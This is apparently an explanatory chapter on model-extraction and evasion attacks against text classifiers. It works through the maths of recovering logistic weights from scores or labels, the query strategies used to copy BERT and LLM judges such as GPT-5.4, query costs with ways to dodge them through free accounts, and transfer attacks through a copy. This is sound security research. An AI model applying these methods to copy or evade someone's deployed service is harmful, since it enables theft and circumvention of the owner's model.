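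| Text | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds | What it reveals | From two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was okay | 0.450 | −0.20 | intercept −0.2 | −0.20 |
| The film was okay | 0.475 | −0.10 | film +0.1 | +0.12 |
| The film was dull | 0.154 | −1.70 | dull −1.6 | −1.65 |
| The film was tedious | 0.269 | −1.00 | tedious −0.9 | −0.91 |
| The film was slow | 0.354 | −0.60 | slow −0.5 | −0.54 |
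| The film was uninspired | 0.450 | −0.20 | uninspired −0.1 | −0.12 |
| The film was funny | 0.750 | +1.10 | funny +1.2 | +1.18 |

"The film was dull" and "The film was okay" share the intercept and three words, so subtracting the second log-odds from the first cancels those terms and leaves −1.70 − (−0.10) = −1.6. This is the weight of "dull" minus the weight of "okay". It equals the weight of "dull" because "okay" has a weight of 0 in the toy model. An attacker who isn't sure of that can delete "dull" instead of replacing it. If the service accepts an empty text, its answer gives the intercept directly.

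How much the attacker learns depends on the texts chosen. "The dull film" and "the film dull" contain the same words, so a bag-of-words model gives both the same score and the second query adds no information. If "dull" and "film" appeared only together, the attacker would learn the sum of their weights but not each weight separately. Some bag-of-words models also have weights for pairs of neighbouring words. In these models, replacing "okay" with "dull" also changes the pair "was okay" to "was dull", and the weight of each pair is another unknown.

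Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on two-label logistic models trained on public datasets. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the targets on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the targets' by less than a billionth. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The number of queries depends only on how many weights the model has, so training on more reviews doesn't make it harder to copy.

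They also extracted models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. Extracting one model, trained on census data, took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The query count includes those used to work out how Amazon converted numerical inputs before applying the weights. The copy matched the target on all tested inputs.

None of these models took text as input, but Tramèr and colleagues believed that bag-of-words conversion would be easy to reverse-engineer too. Text models would differ mainly in size. Copying a sentiment model with 20,000 words would take 20,001 queries, which would have cost about $10 at the lowest price Google then allowed, $0.50 per thousand. The attacker could also skip rare words and accept a copy that gets them wrong.

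### Rounded probabilities

Rounding limits how precisely the attacker can calculate the log-odds. If the toy model rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.15 for the sentence with "dull" and 0.48 for the one with "okay", which gives "dull" a weight of −1.65. The exact probabilities could be from 0.145 to 0.155 and from 0.475 to 0.485, so the weight could be between about −1.71 and −1.60.

A second pair of texts can narrow this range. The model returns 0.38 for "a dull, funny film" and 0.75 for "an okay, funny film", which puts the weight between −1.64 and −1.54. The two ranges overlap only from −1.64 to −1.60.

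Even without this refinement, the two-decimal copy gives the same label as the target on all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of the toy model's six words. With one decimal, the copy disagrees with the target on five combinations. One of these is "funny", "tedious" and "slow", which the copy labels positive and the target labels negative.

Rounding a probability causes larger errors in the log-odds when the probability is near 0 or 1. Around 0.5, a rounding error of 0.005 shifts the log-odds by 0.02, but a reported 0.01 could stand for any log-odds between about −5.3 and −4.2, and a reported 0.00 gives only an upper limit. The attacker can avoid these extremes by putting a strongly negative word in a text with positive ones.

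Tramèr and colleagues found similar results for logistic models with more than two labels. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still far better than ones made from labels alone.

The method also works on a deployed medical model, with some loss of precision. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, attacked LORIS, a logistic model on a US government website that estimates how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The website accepts only positive values, so they could not set the inputs to 0. Instead, they compared pairs of imaginary patients who differed in one measurement and divided the difference in log-odds by the difference in that measurement. The site also shows a rounded probability rather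 than the model's own output, so they first had to approximate that output from the displayed value.

They used the recovered weights to infer which groups of patients the developers had trained the model on, and compared the results with those from the real weights, which the developers had published. With either set, the attack identified the true training group with over 0.99 confidence. But with the recovered weights, it also gave 0.81 confidence to a group the developers had used only for testing, compared with 0.0007 with the real weights. The mistake is understandable because the test group came from the same original dataset, but it shows that errors too small to ruin a copy's predictions can still mislead someone who studies its weights.

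### Models that read context

In a model such as BERT, where a word's contribution depends on its neighbours, the contributions of the shared words don't cancel, so the difference in log-odds measures only the effect of that swap in that sentence.

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with IMDB film reviews. They gave BERT and a linear model two pieces of text, first separately and then joined. The linear model's log-odds for the joined text followed from adding its results for the pieces, but BERT's did not.

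Leemann and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer version of such a network cannot give each word a fixed weight and add the weights up. The layer takes a weighted average of the words, with shares that always sum to 1. The average is therefore the same for a text that contains only "dull" whether the word appears once or ten times, while a model that added −1.6 for each occurrence would give a different score for each length. The proof leaves out the numbers that BERT adds for each word's position, but in experiments they found that real models with these numbers also fail to behave additively.

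Scores still help an attacker to copy a neural network, but *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) notes that they don't reduce the recovery of a deep network to ordinary linear regression. However, *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves that an attacker who can calculate the inputs to a logistic output layer can recover that layer exactly from scores. If a company used a published BERT network unchanged and trained only a new output layer, an attacker could download the network, calculate the layer's 768 inputs for each text and solve for its weights and intercept with 769 queries. Fine-tuning normally changes the rest of the network as well, so the attacker no longer knows those inputs.

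### Recovering weights from labels

With label-only access, the attacker cannot subtract log-odds but can still compare the weights of two words by finding how many uses of one offset the other. Suppose a version of the toy model counts how often each word occurs, so that two uses of "dull" contribute −3.2. A text with "dull" ten times and "funny" 13 times scores −0.2 − 16 + 15.6 = −0.6, which is negative. A fourteenth "funny" raises the score to +0.6 and changes the label. The weight of "dull" is therefore roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times that of "funny", with the opposite sign. The true ratio is 1.33.

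The intercept makes this estimate slightly inexact, but its influence shrinks as the text gets longer. With 100 uses of "dull", the label changes between 133 and 134 uses of "funny", so the ratio is close to 1.33 or 1.34. The attacker can learn only ratios from labels. Doubling every weight and the intercept doubles every score but changes no label, so the attacker can copy the labels exactly without learning the probabilities.

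The method fails if the model records only whether a word is present, as the original toy model does. Ten uses of "dull" then count the same as one, and adding more of "funny" changes nothing. The text stays negative, so the attacker learns only that "dull" outweighs "funny". Any weight for "dull" below −1.1 would give the same labels on all 64 combinations of words, because the other words can never raise the score above +1.1. No number of queries can therefore distinguish a weight of −1.6 from −16, but an attacker who wants only the labels doesn't need the exact weight.

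### The cheapest text that evades the model

Lowd and Meek developed a theory of this kind of limited knowledge in *Adversarial Learning*, their 2005 paper on spam filters. Their attacker has an ideal spam message and wants the message closest to it that gets through, which doesn't require a complete copy of the filter. In the simplest case, closeness is measured by the number of words added or removed. The attacker also has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and sees only the filter's labels. A class of filters counts as learnable if the attacker can always find the closest message that gets through with a number of queries that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

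Some filters are not learnable in this sense. Lowd and Meek describe one that lets only two messages through. If the attacker starts with the less desirable of the two, they can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Linear filters are much easier to learn because each word pushes the score in the same direction whatever else the message contains.

Even so, it can be hard to find out which words matter when the filter records only presence or absence. Lowd and Meek look for a sign witness, a pair of texts that differ in one word and get different labels. The pair shows whether that word's weight is positive or negative. In the toy model, 32 pairs of word combinations differ only in "film", and only one is a witness. A text with "funny", "tedious" and "uninspired" scores 0, just short of positive, and adding "film" raises it to +0.1. In every other pair, the remaining words outweigh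 "film".

To find a witness for a word with a small weight, the attacker must make the other words balance almost exactly. This resembles subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a given total. Lowd and Meek use subset sum to prove that deciding whether a witness exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, even for someone who knows the weights.

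Their algorithm avoids the difficulty by never trying to learn every weight. It starts from the message that gets through and makes it more like the ideal spam:

1. List the words in which the current message differs from the ideal one.
2. Undo each of these changes in turn, and keep it undone if the message still gets through.
3. Try replacing any two remaining changes with one new change, and keep the replacement if the message still gets through.
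4. Repeat until neither step helps.

The same procedure works on the toy model if "getting through" means a positive label. Suppose the ideal text is "a dull, slow film", which scores −2.2, and the starting text is "a funny scene", which scores +1.0. They differ by four words in the model's vocabulary: the starting text lacks "dull", "slow" and "film", and adds "funny". Restoring "dull" makes the text negative, so the algorithm leaves it out. It can restore "slow" and "film" but can't remove "funny". The result is "a funny, slow film", which scores +0.6. It differs from the ideal text by two changes, which is the minimum because no single change would make the ideal text positive.

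Lowd and Meek prove that the algorithm never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the score must move by G points and the optimal message achieves this with m changes. At least one of those changes must move the score by G/m points or more. If the algorithm stopped with more than 2m changes, leaving out any one of them would make the rest fall short of G. The rest would still include m separate pairs, so at least one pair would move the score by less than G/m. Replacing that pair with the optimal message's best change would keep the message acceptable and save one change, so the algorithm would not have stopped. If the two messages share some changes, a similar argument applies to the others.

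They tested a faster version on two filters trained on the Hotmail messages from their good-word experiments, running it 1,000 times for each filter and word list. These are the medians.

| Filter | Words available | Changes | Changes ÷ minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| logistic regression | 23,000 | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
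| logistic regression | 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

The worst result was 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guarantee. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the queries by about 90% and required only a few more changes. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first sign witness (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for logistic regression). Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually overcome this failure by starting with different messages.

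The guarantee is less useful for reviews because the edit with the lowest penalty can reverse the writer's opinion, as when "dull" became "funny" in the example above. An attacker could assign a higher penalty to changes that alter the meaning, but the factor-of-two guarantee for present-or-absent words holds only when every change has the same penalty.

### Finer searches with continuous inputs

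If the inputs can take any value, as with measurements rather than words, the attacker can get as close as necessary to the point where the label changes. Lowd and Meek use this to estimate all the weights. Suppose the toy model accepted fractional amounts of each word. The attacker first finds the amount of "funny" at which the label changes, which is 0.167, and adds one more unit. The attacker then adds "dull" until the label changes back, which takes 0.75 units. Since 0.75 units of "dull" cancel one unit of "funny", the weight of "dull" is 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as large as that of "funny". The intercept doesn't affect this result because the search started where the score was 0.

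Each of these searches repeatedly halves an interval. If the label changes between 0 and 1, testing 0.5 shows which half contains the change, and ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth. Once the attacker knows the relative weights, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the input with the largest weight relative to its cost. Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost for any ε above 0, even when changes have different costs. Word counts fall between the two cases, since a longer text allows a finer comparison but a count can't be a fraction.

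*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) later separated evasion from recovery more completely. It searches directly for an evading input that requires nearly the least change to the original, without estimating the weights, and needs fewer queries for linear classifiers than Lowd and Meek's method. It also covers classifiers with curved boundaries if the inputs with one of the two labels form a convex region, so that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a further result that any classifier that can be learned efficiently can also be reverse-engineered efficiently.

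Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs to copy a model when it returns only labels, without scores. On their two-label logistic models, Lowd and Meek's line searches took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations with the scores. If the same ratio held for a sentiment model with 20,000 words, the attacker would need about a million queries.

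A method that needs fewer queries sends some random inputs, trains a logistic model on the labels, and then repeatedly queries the inputs that model is least certain about and retrains. After 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the targets on more than 99% of tested inputs. The method worked about as well when the service itself converted categories into yes-or-no inputs, a conversion that makes line searches impossible.

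Recovering weights from labels alone is much harder for a deep network than for a linear model. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, studied networks whose units switch on or off depending on the input. A single unit that is almost always on can block the recovery, because the attacker needs an input that switches it off to learn its weights. Such inputs become exponentially harder to find as the network gets deeper, so the number of queries can grow far faster than it does for a linear model.

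## How a neural sentiment model is copied through queries

An attacker who can't solve for a network's weights can train another network to produce the same outputs. The copy won't be functionally equivalent to the target but may agree with it on nearly all ordinary reviews.

### The procedure

1. Collect or generate texts to use as queries. They need no labels.
2. Send each text to the target model and store the answer, which is either a probability for each label or just a label.
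3. Download a public pretrained model such as BERT and add a new output layer.
4. Fine-tune this model on the stored pairs, treating the target's answers as correct.
5. Measure the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target on new texts.

Step 4 is ordinary fine-tuning with the target model in place of human annotators. For each query, the training program tries to reduce

−(p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)),

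where p is the target's probability for "positive" and q is the copy's. This loss is lowest when q equals p. If the target returns only labels, p is always 1 or 0, and training pushes the copy towards certainty on every query.

The attacker can estimate the copy's agreement with the target by keeping some of the answered queries out of training. To estimate accuracy, the attacker needs texts with known correct labels. Researchers usually measure both on the test reviews of the target's own dataset, which a real attacker may not have.

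### Copying BERT on SST-2

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried this on the larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2. Their simulated attacker had no film reviews but started from the same public BERT model. It sent 67,349 queries, as many as SST-2 has training examples, built from Wikipedia articles in two ways.

The first way is to take the length of a Wikipedia sentence and draw that many words at random from the 10,000 most common ones. One result was "identifying Prior destroyers Ontario retaining singles", which the target labelled negative with a probability of 80%. The second way is to take real sentences and replace any word outside those 10,000 with a random one from the list. This produced "The hamlet was established in Light", which the target labelled positive with a probability of 99.99%.

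| Model | Answers used | Accuracy | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | | 93.1% | |
| copy from random strings | probabilities | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| copy from Wikipedia sentences | probabilities | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| copy from Wikipedia sentences | labels only | 91.3% | 94.2% |

The agreement figures show how many of the target's mistakes the copies repeat. The target mislabels 6.9% of the test sentences and the second copy 8.6%. They disagree on 5.1%, and exactly one of them is wrong on each of those sentences. Both are wrong on (6.9 + 8.6 − 5.1)/2 = 5.2%, so the copy repeats about three quarters of the target's mistakes. Some of this overlap would occur without copying, because certain sentences are hard for every model or have doubtful labels.

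The copies match their targets much less closely on strange inputs. Krishna and colleagues found this with a model that finds answers to questions in a paragraph. They scored agreement by how many words two answers share, on a scale up to 100. The copy scored 86.6 on real questions but only 59.2 on new queries of the kind it had trained on. Five target models that differed only in their random starting points showed a similar drop when compared with each other, from 90.4 on real questions to 53.0 on the Wikipedia-based queries. Answers to such queries depend heavily on chance differences in training, so even a second model trained on the real data would not reproduce them.

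Hiding the probabilities reduced the sentiment copy's agreement with the original model by only 0.7 percentage points, or about six of the 872 test sentences. Scores mattered far more for the logistic models in the previous section, where the attacker used them to calculate exact weights. An approximate copy can learn from thousands of labels instead.

Probabilities also add little when the target's top probability is always close to 100%, because training treats 99.99% and 98.6% as nearly the same. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, show that an attacker can enlarge the difference by dividing the log-odds by a constant, for both the target's answers and the copy's. With a constant of 10, the two probabilities become 72% and 60%. This method improved copies of image models, but it requires precise probabilities, and a service that rounds to two decimals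 would return 1.00 and 0.99.

### Smaller budgets

Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of queries. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the same number of real, labelled examples from SST-2.

| Queries or examples | Random strings | Wikipedia sentences | Labelled SST-2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,735 | 75.9% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| 13,470 | 87.5% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
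| 33,675 | 89.0% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| 67,349 | 90.1% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| 673,490 | 90.1% | 91.4% | |

With Wikipedia sentences as queries, a tenth of the full query budget brought the copy's accuracy within four percentage points of the target's. Accuracy stopped rising after about 34,000 queries, and even ten times the full budget did not close the remaining gap. The kind of text in the queries was probably the limit at that stage, since few Wikipedia sentences resemble a film review.

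Sentiment classification is one of the easier tasks to copy. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible labels, the copy reached only 77.8% accuracy, compared with the target's 85.8%, even though the attacker sent nearly 400,000 queries.

### Why nonsense queries work

Krishna and colleagues attribute their results to pretraining. A copy that starts from BERT already has useful representations of English and only has to learn how to map them to the target's labels. For example, pretraining tends to give "dull" and "tedious" similar embeddings, so a copy that learns about one word from a query probably also learns something about the other.

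They tested the explanation on the question-answering task by training a small network with no language-model pretraining. It scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 when it learned from the Wikipedia-based queries. A pretrained BERT copy lost much less, scoring 86.1 with the Wikipedia-based queries against 90.6 for a model trained on the real data. The small network could evidently learn the task, but it needed realistic questions.

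The attacker doesn't need to know which pretrained model the target's owner started from. On both tasks where the researchers tried different combinations, copies built from the larger BERT were always more accurate than copies built from the smaller BERT, whichever version the target used. A copy built from XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, was better still at answering questions (89.2 compared with 86.1), even though the target was a BERT model. Some of a copy's ability therefore comes from the public model the attacker downloads, and that model's quality matters more than whether it matches the target.

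An attacker copying a model can use nonsense queries because they don't have to make sense to a person. Such queries would be useless for evasion, where a text has to meet constraints on meaning and grammar. Krishna and colleagues showed graduate students some of the question-answering queries on which all five of their target models gave the same answer. The students gave that answer to 23% of the Wikipedia-based queries and 22% of the random ones, compared with 77% agreement with the correct answer on real questions.

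Nonsense queries on which the five targets agreed produced much better copies than the same number on which they disagreed, probably because the shared answers reflect the task and the others mostly reflect chance. An attacker faces only one target and can't make this comparison directly, so Krishna and colleagues suggest training several copies and checking where the copies agree.

### Why text attackers rarely construct boundary queries

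An attacker learns very little from a query if the copy already predicts the target's answer with near certainty. The most informative queries should lie close to the boundary where the target changes its label. Attackers on image models can make such queries by adjusting the pixels of any photograph until the model is as unsure as possible.

Krishna and colleagues tried something similar for text with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose word or character swaps, and had limited success. One difficulty is that words, unlike pixels, can't be changed in small steps, so a single swap may move the text well past the decision boundary.

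HotFlip also needs a model's weights, and the attacker has only those of the unfinished copy. A text on the copy's boundary may be far from the target's. The attacker could instead search for the target's boundary with queries, but the label-only evasion methods described earlier often use 50 to 1,000 queries on a single text. The attacker could use the same queries to get the target's answers for that many different sentences.

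Even for images, simpler methods have outperformed this one. Zhu and colleagues note that altered images take a long time to make and that the target often labels them wrongly or ambiguously, which makes it harder for the copy to learn the task. They tested methods on a target that labelled 95.0% of small colour photographs correctly. An older boundary-seeking attack used 500,000 altered images as queries and produced a copy with 87.7% accuracy. Their own method reached 94.4% with 100,000 ordinary photographs from another dataset. It favoured categories whose names were close in meaning to the target's labels. It also trained the copy differently, so the choice of photographs explains only part of the improvement.

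### Choosing a few hundred queries

An attacker can select sentences that the copy is uncertain about from a large collection instead of constructing them. *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used this method, called active learning, to copy small convolutional text classifiers with Wikipedia sentences. The attacker starts with a random batch, then repeatedly sends the target the sentences on which the copy is least certain and retrains the copy, as in Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attack on logistic models. Checking the copy's certainty requires no queries to the target.

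Uncertainty here means entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the copy assigns to label i. With two labels, entropy is 1 when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, 0.47 when they are 90% and 10%, and 0.08 when they are 99% and 1%.

This approach is weak early on because a copy trained on only a few dozen answers can't reliably identify which queries would improve it most. The target also tends to give random Wikipedia sentences the same label. When Dai and colleagues sent random sentences to a hate-speech detector, one label outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1.

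In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) deal with both problems before sending any queries. Their attacker first selects sentences that suit the task, using a public language model trained to predict whether one statement follows from another. For a film-review classifier, the attacker uses this model to estimate the probability that "This is a movie review" follows from each Wikipedia sentence, and keeps the sentences that score at least 95%. Wikipedia articles about films often summarise what critics thought, so the filter finds plenty of sentences that praise or criticise a film.

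The attacker then removes near-duplicates. The program represents each remaining sentence by an embedding and sorts the sentences into as many clusters as there are queries in the budget. From each cluster it sends only the sentence closest to the centre. With a budget of 201, the target therefore receives 201 sentences that differ from one another about as much as the collection allows. (Finding the most varied set exactly is NP-hard, so clustering is a shortcut.)

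Dai and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ones. The target returned only labels, and both the target and the copy were the smaller version of BERT. The table gives average agreement over ten runs.

| Choice of queries | SST-2: 201 | SST-2: 335 | SST-2: 536 | IMDB: 120 | IMDB: 200 | IMDB: 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random, in one batch | 67.8% | 76.6% | 78.6% | 53.4% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
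| random, in several rounds | 73.9% | 81.6% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| least certain, in several rounds | 74.1% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| MeaeQ | 82.5% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 65.3% | 73.4% | 79.9% |

The first IMDB copy learned almost nothing from the random sentences, since a copy that gave every review the same label would also agree with the target about half the time. On SST-2, picking the least certain sentences was no better than picking at random over the same number of rounds, but on IMDB it helped once the budget reached 320.

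MeaeQ's results also varied less between runs. With 201 queries on SST-2, their standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for a single random batch. The best of the ten random runs reached 80.7%, close to MeaeQ's average, but an attacker can't rely on getting that result.

The relevance filter improved the copy of the SST-2 model at every budget that Dai and colleagues tried. Clustering mattered less as the budget grew, as expected. If the budget is large enough to send every sentence that passes the filter, each sentence forms its own cluster, so clustering no longer affects which sentences are sent.

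Random reviews from the IMDB training set made better queries than the Wikipedia text selected by MeaeQ. When Dai and colleagues used these reviews, the copy's agreement with the target on IMDB was 75.5% with 120 queries and 84.7% with 320, compared with 65.3% and 79.9% for MeaeQ. These figures slightly overstate what an attacker could expect, because the target was trained on the same reviews. Short film-review texts from SST-2 gave 70.8% and 76.5%, which is better than MeaeQ with 120 queries but worse with 320. Anyone can collect film reviews from public websites, so an attacker needs MeaeQ less for copying a sentiment model than for copying a classifier of, say, medical notes.

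#### Do random words work?

Dai and colleagues also tried random strings of words and report, without giving figures, that these did not work well. This seems to contradict Krishna and colleagues, whose copy reached 90.1% accuracy with such strings.

The difference in query budget is enough to explain it. The smallest budget in Krishna and colleagues' experiment was 6,735 queries, more than 30 times the 201 that Dai and colleagues started with. At 6,735 queries, copies trained on random strings reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for copies trained on Wikipedia sentences. The gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points only at 67,349 queries. The copy seems to learn much less from a random string than from a real sentence, and a large budget makes up for this. Dai and colleagues' attacker also saw only labels. Krishna and colleagues tested Wikipedia sentences under that condition, but not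 random strings.

### Copying a language model's judgements

The procedure needs only texts and answers, so it also works when the target is a general language model prompted to classify. The attacker then copies how the model performs that one task. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of language-model services, cites research in which imitations of chat models mostly picked up their style and rarely their knowledge or abilities, but a classification task is a much narrower target.

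In one experiment, Dai and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, to detect hate speech. A copy based on RoBERTa, a BERT-family model, was trained on about 1,500 of GPT-3.5's labels for texts selected by MeaeQ, and it agreed with GPT-3.5 on 85.4% of test texts. A copy trained on random sentences reached 64.4% accuracy and 59.8% agreement. These are the best results from ten attempts, so a typical attack would do worse.

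Many people train small classifiers on a language model's labels simply to save money. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) estimate in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* that labelling 6.2 million tweets on four questions with GPT-4 would have cost nearly $9,000. To test a cheaper method, they had GPT-4 label 1,000 texts for each of 14 social science classification tasks, then fine-tuned BERT on the labelled texts.

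They report recall, the share of a category's texts that the model finds, and precision, the share of the texts it puts in that category that belong there.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| BERT trained on human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 |

GPT-4 put too many texts in the category, and so did the BERT model trained on its labels. BERT trained on human labels more often left out texts that belonged. These results are medians over the 14 tasks and don't measure agreement on individual texts, but they suggest that the copy learned GPT-4's tendency to include too many texts as well as the task itself.

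Such copies can be unstable. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa five times on each of several sets of labels, including human labels and labels from two small language models with three billion and seven billion parameters. For IMDB sentiment, replacing human labels with the larger model's labels slightly lowered both accuracy, from 93.8% to 93.0%, and the share of test texts that got the same label in all five runs, from 90.0% to 86.6%. For the political stance of statements in party manifestos, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 71.5% and the share with a stable label from 82.0% to 30.5%.

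If five copies don't all give a text the same label, at least one of them must disagree with the target, so instability limits the copies' average agreement with the target. The copies disagreed with one another on 69.5% of the manifesto texts, so their average agreement with the annotator can't have exceeded 30.5% + (4/5 × 69.5%), or about 86%. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 97% for IMDB.

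Lu and Smith also found that accuracy levels off early when a language model supplies the labels, because more labels can't correct its systematic errors. An attacker who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes would benefit from this, although it is a drawback for someone who wants an accurate classifier.

#### Judges that give scores

Developers now use language models as judges to score the output of other models. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied several such judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 600 queries. Each query contained an instruction and one response to it, and the judge returned a whole number from 1 to 10 with no probabilities.

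The attacker favours instructions that differ from earlier ones, for which the copy's predictions are uncertain, or that expose a bias in the copy. The program tests for bias by adding empty phrases to a response to see whether its score rises, or by swapping the order of two responses to see whether the preferred one changes. The attacker also gets extra training data from each answer. Scores of 8, 5 and 5 for three responses to the same instruction imply two preferences, one tie and a ranking, so the copy can learn to compare responses without further queries.

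A 1.7-billion-parameter copy of the judge GPT-5.4 gave the same score as the original on 38% of test responses and came within one point on 59%. It matched the original's choice between two responses 77% of the time. The abstract's highest figure for scoring, 73.3%, is the share of scores within one point for a copy of a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That copy matched the score exactly 54.0% of the time. Larger copies did better. A 32-billion-parameter copy of GPT-5.4 matched about half the scores exactly and 90% of the choices between two responses.

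These percentages are lower than the sentiment results, but matching one of ten scores is also harder than matching one of two labels. Choosing between two responses is closer to the sentiment task, although it also allows a tie.

Selecting queries carefully helped little here. When Sun and colleagues chose instructions at random and kept everything else the same, exact matches fell by only about one percentage point, and matches within one point fell by about two percentage points. Selection could help much more in the MeaeQ experiments, because most random Wikipedia sentences had nothing to do with films. In *JudgeStealer*, every candidate was already an instruction with a response, the kind of text the judge normally scores.

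#### Queries written by language models

An attacker who lacks suitable texts can ask a language model to write some. The responses in *JudgeStealer* came from 25 language models of different sizes, which gave the attacker a mixture of good and bad answers. An attacker copying a sentiment model could ask for a mixture of favourable, hostile and lukewarm reviews. Real film reviews worked better than Wikipedia sentences, which suggests that generated reviews would make good queries if they were varied enough.

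Having a model write the instructions as well looks less promising, though the evidence is limited. Lion, one of the older attacks that Sun and colleagues used for comparison, generates instructions that are difficult for the copy. On one dataset, its copies of GPT-5.4 matched 11% of the scores exactly with one starting model and 20% with another, compared with 25% and 19% for copies trained on randomly chosen instructions. Lion was designed to imitate general chat ability, so it may not suit this task.

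Lu and Smith argue that when real texts are plentiful, it is better to have a language model label them than to have it both write and label new ones. Generated texts can differ systematically from real ones, which adds errors beyond those in the labels.

### What a copy costs

Krishna and colleagues estimated that their 67,349 queries would cost $62.35 at Google's prices for sentiment analysis at the time. That is the price of 62,349 requests at $1 per thousand, so they seem to have subtracted 5,000 free requests. On the same terms, the 6,735 queries that produced a copy with 89.6% accuracy would cost less than $2, and MeaeQ's 201 queries would be free. Google counted texts of more than 1,000 characters as several requests, so full-length reviews would cost more than short sentences.

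Querying prompted language models costs a similar amount today. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez estimated for short film-review snippets, 67,349 queries would cost about $13 to $40. Running a fine-tuned BERT is far cheaper, so an attacker with many reviews to classify would soon recover the cost of the queries.

An attacker may be able to avoid even these charges. Krishna and colleagues mention spreading the queries over several accounts with free allowances, or sending them through a free web page that uses the target model. They therefore emphasize that the costs are low more than the exact amounts.

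Extraction is cheap, but training directly on labelled data can produce a more accurate sentiment model. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, training on SST-2's own labelled examples gave 93.1% accuracy, while the best copy in their main comparison reached 91.4%. SST-2 is public, so anyone can train the more accurate model of film-review sentiment without sending any queries. Extraction saves money mainly when labelled texts are scarce, for example in a specialised field or a language with few datasets.

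An attacker who needs the target's particular mistakes still has to query it, because an independently trained model may fail on different reviews.

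## Using an extracted model to find evasive texts

A copy runs on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can read its weights, calculate gradients and test any number of edits without querying the target. This allows a two-stage attack, in which the attacker first copies the target model, then searches for adversarial examples on the copy and sends the target only the finished texts. An adversarial example made on one model is said to transfer if it also fools another.

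### When mistakes carry over

The attack relies on the copy and the target making the same mistakes on altered texts, and a small error in the copy can make it fail. Suppose a copy of the toy sentiment model has every weight right except the one for "slow", which is −0.1 instead of −0.5. The attacker wants a positive label for "a slow, dull film with one funny scene".

| Version | Copy's score | Target's score |
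|---|---|---|
| original | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| "dull" becomes "tedious" | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| "dull" becomes "uninspired" | +0.9 | +0.5 |

An attack that stops as soon as the copy's label changes would choose "tedious", which the target still labels negative. "Uninspired" changes the label on both models because it raises the copy's score above 0 by more than the copy's error of 0.4. Attackers who rely on transfer therefore often keep altering the text after the copy's label changes, which usually preserves less of the original meaning. For example, Guo and colleagues found that texts from their attack GBDA transferred better when they reduced the penalty for differing from the original.

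The idea of attacking through a copy comes from work on images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, sent them to MetaMind and trained a first copy on the labels it returned. They then made a new image from each one by shifting it in the direction that most affected the copy's output, had MetaMind label the new images, and retrained the copy. They did this six times, doubling the number of images each time, and ended with 6,400.

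This copy labelled only 67.0% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network mislabelled 78.7% of the images that the researchers altered using it. When they built a copy starting from 150 standard test images, it labelled 81.2% of test digits correctly, and the network mislabelled 84.2% of the altered images. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.2% and 88.9% of images altered using logistic regression copies, each built with 800 queries. The digits stayed readable, but each pixel could change by about 77 of 255 brightness levels, compared with the 8 levels now usual in tests on colour images.

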